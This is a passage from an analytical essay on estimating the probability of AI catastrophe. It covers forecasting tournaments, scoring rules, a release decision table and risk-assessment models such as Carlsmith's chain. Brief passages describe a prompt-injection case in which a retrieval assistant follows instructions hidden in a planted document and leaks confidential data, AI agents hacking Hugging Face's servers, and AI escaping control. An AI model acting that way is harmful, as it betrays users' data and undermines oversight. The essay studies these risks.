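The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score these forecasts, and nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. They therefore rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some practical tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it depends on people getting closer to the truth when they try harder. If there is little evidence to find, participants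 can most easily predict each other's forecasts by starting from the medians of the last tournament, so a shared mistake could last for a long time.

A follow-up project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Specialists also disagree among themselves. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom* reports a survey from December 2024 in which researchers' median estimate for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with a quarter giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 25% or more.

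The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the choice of people asked. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal cites an experiment the institute ran on members of the public. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. The institute then gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The lightning example may have pulled answers down, but asking for a percentage may also have pulled them up, so we can't tell from the experiment which answer was better. Experts may be harder to sway, but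 they also have no observed frequency to check their estimates against.

### Whether anyone can check a forecaster's skill

Organisers of forecasting contests score people on many questions and trust those who score best. Two common measures are the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that neither score would show that a forecaster greatly overestimates small risks.

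In one thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts it would take before F was 95% likely to have the better score.

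Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. G makes a mistake only on events whose true probability is below this minimum, which are a fraction ε, or 1%, of all events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε with the log score and ε² with the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to order ε² and ε³, or roughly one in 10,000 and one in a million. Luck has a much larger effect, because the variance of individual scores is about 0.1 under both rules. If each forecaster makes N forecasts, luck changes the average score by about √(0.1/N), which has to be much smaller than F's advantage for the advantage to be detected. N must therefore be of order 1/ε⁴ for the log score, or about a hundred million forecasts, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or about a trillion.

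These totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on every event with a true probability of at least 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. The number of questions needed would then fall to roughly a hundred thousand under either rule. Only about a thousand of those would concern events less likely than 1%, so an organiser could save effort by asking only those. Larger errors take fewer questions to find. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that result had only a 5% chance if the forecasts were right.

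Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of small risks "empirically undetectable". A harder problem is finding a thousand unlikely events that resemble an AI catastrophe. Someone who is good at estimating the chance of a volcanic eruption or a bank failure might still misjudge the chance that people lose control of an AI system, and a larger contest would not solve that problem.

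Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score encourages high estimates. The penalty is infinite for giving zero probability to an event that happens, but very small for giving 1% to one that doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be one in a million, 0.1% or 15%. The forecaster can expect the best log score by reporting the average, about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle figure, 0.1%, may be closer to what people mean by someone's true belief. But the developer's risk calculation needs the average, because expected value changes in proportion to p. At 5% the developer should stage the release, even though the forecaster thinks the right figure is probably much lower.

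The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects such as biological weapons, renewable energy and AI progress. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but AI systems reached it that July. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

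Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of existential risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, since the developer can't choose between 3% and 0.38% by checking which group was more accurate. But it weakens their claim that if either group deserves more trust, it is the superforecasters.

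Participants also showed some skill in the check, doing far better than educated members of the public. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend, or another that assumed nothing would change. Neither program would be much use for forecasting an event that breaks every trend.

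Forecasting software may make larger tests practical. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how well this ability extends to unusual ones. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of many sizes, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People can observe the smaller disasters and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

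An exercise by titotal shows how risky that step is. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths in an attack and how often attacks of that size occur. Extending that relationship to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of about three in a billion that terrorism causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the calculation extrapolates seven more. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller. For AI, there are far fewer deaths to extrapolate from, and they would come from today's systems instead of the ones people fear.

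### What the figures recommend

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the panel that Narayanan advises. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. A developer that may already have built a superhuman agent should pay more attention to the rapid scenario.

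If the developer used the estimates for 2100 as p, the deployment table would give these results:

| Estimate | p | Deploy | Stage | Best act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Sceptical group in the follow-up project | 0.12% | 98.7 | 59.8 | Deploy |
| Superforecasters in 2022, median | 0.38% | 95.8 | 59.5 | Deploy |
| Experts in 2026, slow progress, median | 2% | 78 | 57.2 | Deploy |
| AI experts in 2022, median | 3% | 67 | 55.8 | Deploy |
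| Experts in 2026, rapid progress, median | 10% | −10 | 46 | Stage |
| AI experts in 2022, 75th percentile | 12% | −32 | 43.2 | Stage |
| Concerned group in the follow-up project | 20% | −120 | 32 | Stage |

Delay has an expected value of 0 and is never the best option. The two medians from 2022 lead to the same decision, even though one is eight times the other. But the AI experts disagree with each other enough to change the decision, since deploying is best at their median estimate and staging is best at their 75th percentile.

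These results assume a loss of only 1,000, which is low for human extinction. With the loss of 1,000,000 used earlier, staging would be best in every row if it still contained the damage, and delay would be best in every row if the loss under staging grew in proportion. A developer that sets the loss that high therefore needs to know whether staging would contain the damage, which none of these surveys asked about. It doesn't need to decide between superforecasters and AI experts, but it must be confident that p isn't as low as the one in 30 million that the public gave after reading about lightning, because at that probability deploying would be best even with the larger losses.

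These figures are also hard to use as p, the probability that one particular agent proves disastrous, because they estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2100 from all the AI systems that anyone builds. Forecasters may also give low numbers because they expect governments and companies to take precautions. If superforecasters arrived at 0.38% partly by assuming that developers would release their systems in stages, a developer can't use that figure to justify skipping the stages.

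News reports also use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts who judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses enough to count as one. The researchers warned against combining the figures into a single probability, because the categories overlap. A developer who read "more than 10%" as the chance of extinction would misunderstand what the experts estimated.

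### Why forecasters still want numbers

Forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers, so two officials can agree on the phrase while disagreeing greatly about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which astonished many experts. Still, without the number, her listeners could not have found out that they disagreed with her.

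Numbers also let people say in advance how evidence would change their minds. Suppose one adviser puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which the first thinks has a 1% chance of happening and the second an 80% chance. The second adviser would hardly be surprised by the attack and might raise their estimate only to 10.2%. The first would be very surprised and, by the laws of probability, could raise theirs to at most one in 10,000. Their estimates would still be far apart, but the attack would show that the first adviser's expectations about the near future had been wrong.

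Regularly updated forecasts can be valuable even for an event with few close precedents. On Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. But users could watch troops gathering at the border and knew what an invasion involves, whereas there is no agreed equivalent of troop movements for a superhuman agent.

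Harford questions whether even an accurate number would help. He describes a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left the company unprepared. Similarly, if the developer knew p exactly but had no idea how a disastrous agent would do its damage, it would not know which safeguards to build into the stages.

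### Future knowledge and rival theories

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason for doubting long-range forecasts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who could work out a future discovery today would already have made it. The physicist David Deutsch developed the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls attempts to know what cannot yet be known "prophecy". He points out that people in 1900 did not consider nuclear power or the internet improbable, because they had not conceived of them.

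Popper's argument applies to AI in two ways, because whether an agent proves disastrous may depend both on what it discovers and on what people discover about controlling such systems. The developer's p has to cover both. But Popper did not think his argument ruled out every prediction about society, and people can sometimes foresee an effect without foreseeing the knowledge behind it. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* quotes a comment that engineers can predict that a certain design of nuclear power plant might melt down, even if they don't know what cheap electricity will do to civilisation. The argument therefore weakens forecasts about the year 2100 more than it weakens a claim that a particular system, built in a particular way, is likely to escape control soon after its release.

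Another argument for scepticism is compatible with everything Bayesians believe about updating. A probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific theories lead to roughly the same value once people have taken the evidence into account. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical, because new observations of orbits move everyone towards the same estimate. Sceptics argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because rival theories can fit everything that has happened so far and still make completely different predictions.

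Bayes' rule shows why this matters. For two theories A and B and some evidence E,

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E|A) / P(E|B)].

The last term, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better one theory predicted the evidence than the other. If both predicted it equally well, the ratio is 1 and the evidence changes nothing. Suppose an alarming theory gives a 90% chance that the developer's agent is disastrous and a reassuring theory gives 1%. One adviser gives the alarming theory a probability of 80%, so their p is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 72%. Another gives it 5%, for a p of about 5.5%. The first would delay and the second would stage. If both theories predicted that AI systems would keep improving without a catastrophe up to now, ten more years of such history would leave both advisers' estimates unchanged. But evidence a thousand times more likely on the reassuring theory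 would lower them to about 1.4% and 1.0%, and both advisers would deploy.

New evidence may not bring the advisers closer to agreement, even when it matters to them, because they may disagree about what it means. In 2026, AI agents hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It also says that each such report alarms some people, and others then blame poor programming or careless security. One adviser can therefore take the incident as a warning about AI agents while another blames it on careless security.

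Someone could object that this argument gives novelty too much weight. If the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor had ever hit saw one the size of the Moon heading towards them, it would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable. They would have no earlier impacts to count, but they would understand physics. On this view, what people already know about algorithms, economics and politics also provides plenty of evidence about AI, and a sufficiently careful reasoner could use it to settle the question.

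A meteor impact would be new to the inhabitants, but its mechanism would be familiar because they have seen other objects move and fall. Any sensible theory that fits those observations gives nearly the same forecast for the meteor. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. Even for a careful reasoner, more evidence helps only if the rival theories make different predictions about it.

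This is a good answer, but accepting it means accepting that the lack of a reference class is not decisive, because a well-tested theory can take its place, as Narayanan and Kapoor also accept for asteroids. The answer also depends on theories of AI risk making the same predictions up to the moment of disaster, and some probably don't. A theory on which AI systems commonly acquire harmful goals during training should predict more misbehaviour in today's systems than a theory on which they rarely do. Rival camps could therefore agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power without human direction, and on how much seeing it should change their estimates. If they could agree on enough such events, the probability would start to become canonical.

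### What follows from not knowing

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that society should go ahead with AI even if the developer has no defensible estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody at the start of the age of printing could have predicted its effects, which included both the scientific revolution and the spread of Hitler's writings, but that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the printing press. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He also warns that people who argue about the subject at length will talk themselves into pessimism, because it is much easier to describe how things could be destroyed than how they might hold together.

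Some people say they would not board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen replies that nobody has the option of staying on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. In his view, a country that stops developing AI will still face upheaval, but without the benefits of AI and perhaps with a Chinese version of it. Cowen supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

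The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, but that would not be a reason to relax.

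Alexander considers several ways to repair Cowen's argument and finds a problem with each. One is that new inventions have a good record, since people have made about a hundred major ones since farming began and none has killed everyone. But someone else could point to about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one and, on Alexander's account, wiped it out. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, and neither side can win without explaining why its comparison is better. Another repair is that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities and so has a 1% chance. One could say the same of the starship by listing a hundred things the aliens might want, which again splits up the benign outcomes under the principle of indifference. A lack of proof does not make the risk zero either. Alexander recalls that early in 2020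 doctors reassured people that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans, before anyone had done the studies.

Cowen's argument is better than the fallacy suggests, because his reason for going ahead is that standing still isn't safe, which doesn't depend on AI being safe. In the deployment table, this means that delay should have a negative value instead of zero. If that value were -50, staging would be better than delay up to a p of about 79%, instead of 43%. But deploying would still be better than staging only below 4.2%, because the value of delay doesn't affect that comparison. The threat from rivals might affect it. If staging let a competitor get ahead and reduced the benefit of a benign agent from 60 to 20, deploying would be best up to a p of 8%. The developer would still have to believe that p was below 8%, and radical agnosticism can't support that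 belief.

Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is inconsistent with his belief that nobody can forecast this kind of change. His evidence is the record of fire and printing, so he too relies on a reference class. But people can look back only on technologies that humanity survived, which is the same weakness that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the safety case for colliders.

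Astral Codex Ten is less convincing when it proposes an alternative. Alexander argues that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a probability of 50%, which would lead the developer to delay. But this applies the principle of indifference again, and a different list of possibilities would give a different number. His own estimate of a 33% chance of human extinction, which he reached after thinking about the question at length, would lead the developer to stage. He offers it as a judgement, and it is no easier to check than the judgements of the tournament's participants. His argument refutes the inference from ignorance to safety but does not show that catastrophe is likely.

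Narayanan and Kapoor avoid Cowen's conclusion and recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the true risk is negligible. But they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be so sure of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They argue that high estimates need more scrutiny than low ones because anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom has the burden of proof.

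That rule is reasonable for a government considering a ban. It is less clearly right for a developer deciding whether to release an agent, because the release would expose other people to a risk they did not choose. Those people could demand a justification on the same grounds as a company that a government forbids to publish its model. If the developer answered that nobody can know p, they would still have no reason to think p was below 4.2%.

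## Estimating the risk step by step, as engineers do

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into smaller events, estimating the chance of each and combining the results. The operator of a nuclear plant may never have had a meltdown, but it has plenty of records of failed pumps, valves and generators. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power, chemical plants and aviation. Its supporters hope a developer could estimate p in the same way, giving reasons for each step that others can examine.

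### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe at a reactor bursts once in 1,000 years on average (the figures in this example are invented). The reactor shuts down safely if the emergency cooling works, but the core overheats if it doesn't.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. The emergency cooling might fail because both its pumps fail, or because the power supply they share fails. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, both fail one time in 10,000. If the power supply fails one time in 1,000, the cooling fails about 1.1 times in 1,000. Multiplying this by the frequency of burst pipes gives about 1.1 cases of core damage in a million years.

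The operator can test the pumps, even though checking the final estimate directly would mean waiting a million years. The trees also show which improvement is worth paying for. A third pump would reduce the risk by only about 9%, while a second, independent power supply would reduce it about elevenfold. An engineer who overlooked the shared supply would put the risk at one in ten million years, eleven times too low.

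Engineers also base some probabilities on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials, and risk managers often have to use contested expert estimates. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the paper treats the difference between AI and more familiar risks as one of degree. The difference is still large, because the shuttle's engineers could examine seals from earlier flights.

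### Applying the method to an AI system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed attempt to adapt the method. They point out that an assessor can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but cannot divide a modern AI system into such parts. The system may also fail in ways that are not on the tree. So they divide the route from the system to the harm instead.

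Assessors first look for hazards in four categories: what the system can do, what it knows about, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could damage. They imagine each item at the highest level plausible for this system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also consider combinations, because skill at reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network might together allow an attack that no two of them would.

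For each item, assessors consider both harm from incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, such as a correct diagnosis, and harm from competence, where it succeeds at something people don't want. Ordinary accuracy tests can often detect incompetence. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and think these are harder to test for, because a system can succeed in harmful ways that nobody specified in advance.

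The next step is to trace how each hazard could lead to harm, using event trees to work forwards and fault trees to work backwards. One example concerns an AI assistant that looks things up in a collection of documents. An attacker adds a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it during routine work, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply. In a simplified case,

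P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Test results can help assessors estimate the probability of individual steps. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, assessors can use that figure as partial evidence of how likely someone is to get past it, after considering how closely the test resembled real use.

Assessors choose one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity levels. The bands run from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands to exact probabilities because exact figures would be falsely precise for an unprecedented event and harder for assessors to defend.

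This is sensible for ranking hazards, but the bands are too wide for some decisions. The top band contains 42.9%, the value of p at which the developer should switch from staging to delay. A band from 1% to 10% would contain the other switching point, 4.2%. An assessor could therefore choose the right band and still not help the developer decide which act to take.

A bigger problem is that when several scenarios fall under the same heading, the framework takes the highest risk level among them as the overall result. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because an average would let mild scenarios dilute a severe one. But the chance of at least one disaster is usually higher than the chance of the most likely one. If a developer's agent could cause disaster in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, the maximum is 1%, so the developer would deploy. The chance of at least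 one disaster is about 9.6%, which means the developer should stage instead. Engineers doing a nuclear assessment would add up the risk from all the routes.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Two teams might reach different results, people are bad at telling one very small probability from another, and the worked examples may draw assessors' attention away from stranger possibilities. Nobody can validate estimates of events that have never happened. The results also depend on assessors being honest and having no stake in the outcome, a condition that is hard to meet if they work for the developer. A full assessment takes a lot of expert time, and the first version of the assessment workbook was still in early testing when the paper appeared. Wisakanto and colleagues claim only that written assumptions and rough magnitudes are a better basis for decisions than unexamined intuition.

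### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk still handles uncertainty by describing several scenarios instead of modelling probabilities. Cybercrime is an exception, and in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of attack. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI, which develops AI risk management methods.

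Each model calculates an expected yearly loss by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers first estimated each quantity for criminals who make little or no use of AI, drawing on case studies and intelligence about past attacks. They then asked how the quantities would change if the criminals had an AI system with a given score on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. Because the quantities are multiplied, the expected loss would be about five times as large if AI raised all four by half.

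Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the risk models in two rounds, with a discussion between the rounds. To get estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then drew thousands of random combinations from the estimates to produce a range of possible losses.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected loss. An AI system that could reliably complete every task in both tests would increase it much more. No single quantity explained most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published the figures so that experts could find out which steps they disagree about.

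Their results also suggest that the method would be less reliable for a superhuman agent. Experts agreed fairly well about probabilities, which have to lie between 0 and 1, but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers. They also disagreed more as the test tasks became harder, and so disagreed most about the most capable systems. The simulated experts gave lower estimates than the human ones and were more confident, especially about highly capable systems. All nine models start from crimes that people already commit, and there is no such starting point for an agent that pursues goals of its own.

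Building a model can still help people who disagree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which recommends stating uncertainty about AI as probability distributions, describes a dispute in California over disused offshore oil platforms. Oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and government agencies had argued for decades. They used a model to focus the discussion on particular assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations then agreed on a plan. However, everyone could inspect the platforms, which is not the case for a future superhuman agent.

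### How the structure affects the answer

The best-known breakdown of AI catastrophe is a chain of six conditions that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Catastrophe happens by 2070 if all six hold. The first three are that people become able to build advanced AI, have strong incentives to do so, and find it much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems that merely look attractive. The last three are that people give the faulty systems a chance to do serious damage, that those systems go on to disempower humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each condition a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold. Bates reports in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that these probabilities multiplied to about 5% at first, and that Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%.

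Chains like this tend to produce low probabilities. Six conditions that are each 60% likely give less than 5%, and six that are each 80% likely give 26%. The multiplication is correct, but forecasters must estimate each probability as if the earlier conditions had already come true. Someone who has fully accepted that faulty AI systems are in use and doing serious damage should probably give the remaining conditions higher probabilities than they would have at the outset. A forecaster who cautiously gives a moderate probability at every step will get a low result if the chain is long enough.

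Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban the research. If people do build such systems, the systems' goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so

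P(doom) = P(no obstacle) × P(no ban) × P(no alignment) × P(no oversight),

where each term after the first assumes that the earlier protections have failed. If each protection has a 50% chance of failing, the result is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%.

However, the developer should not use these totals as p. It may already have built a superhuman agent, in which case the first two protections have failed, only alignment and oversight are left, and the risk is much higher. The table applies this correction to five sets of estimates from *AI Survival Stories*.

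| Estimates | Obstacle | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) | If powerful AI exists | Best act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% | Deploy |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% | Stage |
| Trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% | Stage |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% | Delay |
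| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% | Delay |

The four middle columns give the chance that each protection works, and the last column uses the corrected figure. Like the survey estimates, that figure is only a rough substitute for p, because it covers every AI system people might build, in this case over thousands of years.

The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each protection fails, but by a factor of 6,561 on the overall risk. Cappelen and colleagues still conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives obstacles and bans a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must also give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75% to keep the total risk below 5%. They think the difficulties facing each protection make such confidence unreasonable. Their argument puts the burden of proof on optimists, whereas Carlsmith's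 chain puts it on people who expect disaster.

Their argument against oversight is that people would have to contain one dangerous system after another for thousands of years, and every safeguard has some chance of failing. A constant 0.1% annual risk would compound to about 63% over a thousand years. The same forecaster could therefore get a low number by listing the conditions for disaster and a high one by listing the occasions on which humanity has to avoid it. Each calculation is valid if its inputs are right, but people's guesses at the inputs are rarely consistent with one another.

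Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the 6% is too low even for someone with no view about any of the protections. People will probably need AI to oversee powerful AI. Grossi divides oversight methods into those that rely on aligned AI and those that don't, and treats each kind as equally likely to be the one that works. If alignment has failed, the first kind isn't available, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%, and the total rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. A third kind of oversight, banning powerful AI altogether, has also failed by this stage, and including it raises the total to 10.4%.

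Grossi also shows that the total risk could be lower, because there may be ways to survive that nobody has listed. If there are four more, each with an even chance of failing, the total drops to 0.39%. He concludes that nobody can justify a particular number, or even a range, without knowing how many ways to survive there are.

His first objection is weaker than it seems, because Cappelen and colleagues already define the chance of oversight failing on the assumption that alignment has failed. A careful forecaster would therefore have allowed for the connection. The objection does count against anyone who chose 50% for lack of a better idea. That choice relies on the principle of indifference, as Grossi admits his own figures do. Like the reactor's shared power supply, a hidden connection between protections can account for most of the risk. Suppose the strong optimist, whose estimate is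 0.01%, allows a 1% chance that all four protections share some weakness, and that doom would then be 50% likely. The total rises to about 0.5%, which is fifty times higher. Ord and colleagues recommend this correction for flawed arguments.

Grossi also points out that trying one protection can weaken another. If governments attempt a ban and it fails, researchers may be behind in learning how to oversee the systems that get built anyway. He suggests something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that could have produced safer reactors. A single multiplication cannot represent this, because the chance that oversight works depends on whether governments attempted a ban.

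The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes using both approaches. A list of ways to survive will probably omit some, such as a world with so many rival AI systems that none can take over, so it tends to overestimate the danger. A list of routes to disaster will also omit some, so it tends to underestimate the danger. Dung therefore treats the first result as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. The bounds are reliable only if the probabilities of the listed items are accurate, and people find those probabilities the hardest part to get right. Bounds that are far apart can still be useful. If the developer could trust a lower bound of 5% and an upper bound of 40%, it would stage the release.

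### Uncertain inputs and two kinds of average

Bates, a health economist, wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. The essay uses a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. Respondents estimated the probability of each step in a modified version of Carlsmith's chain, which assumes that AI as capable as humans already exists.

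| Step, if the earlier ones hold | Average answer |
|---|---:|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than superficially attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
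| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** |

Bates included the third step because Bates was estimating only the risk from AI that escapes human control. When asked directly for the overall probability, respondents gave an average of 23.2%, but Bates's best estimate from the survey is 1.6%. The difference comes from how Bates treats disagreement and averages the results.

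A simpler example shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose disaster requires three steps, and the developer thinks the true probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. There are eight combinations. In one, all three steps are at 99%, and the risk of disaster is 97%. In the other seven, at least one step is at 1%, so the risk is below 1%. The true risk is therefore very likely to be low. Bates's main point is that a single unlikely step is enough to make the whole chain unlikely, so when the inputs are very uncertain, most of the possible results are low.

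But the ordinary average of the eight results is 12.5%, the same as if the developer had put each step at exactly 50%. Spreading out the inputs doesn't change this average as long as they are independent. Bates instead uses the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the eight odds together and takes the eighth root. This gives about 0.15% in the example. With the same beliefs about the steps, the developer would deploy at 0.15% but stage at 12.5%.

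For this decision the developer again needs the ordinary average, because expected value changes in proportion to p. The geometric mean gives too little weight to the one case in which disaster is nearly certain. It is more useful for combining different people's opinions. If three advisers estimate p at 0.01%, 0.1% and 50%, the ordinary average is about 17%, and nearly all of it comes from the third adviser. Someone with good reason to think that adviser is exaggerating might prefer a method that limits the effect of one extreme answer. In Bates's survey, the spread in the answers mostly reflects disagreement between people, so the argument for a geometric mean has some merit. But it has to be based on whom to believe, because a wide spread doesn't by itself make disaster less likely.

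Dependence between the steps can matter even more. If the same factors affect all three steps, so that each has a 99% probability or each has a 1% probability, the ordinary average rises from 12.5% to 48.5%, and the developer should delay. Beliefs about AI may well be linked in this way, since a system that is hard to align might also be hard to contain.

Bates is more persuasive about what to investigate. In the example, if any one step turned out to have a 1% probability, the overall risk would fall below 1%, whatever the other two probabilities were. He therefore recommends spending more on learning whether the world is a high-risk or a low-risk one, and especially on whether alignment is easy. He doesn't treat 1.6% as safe, and says he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried that risk of death.

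### What regulators and companies require

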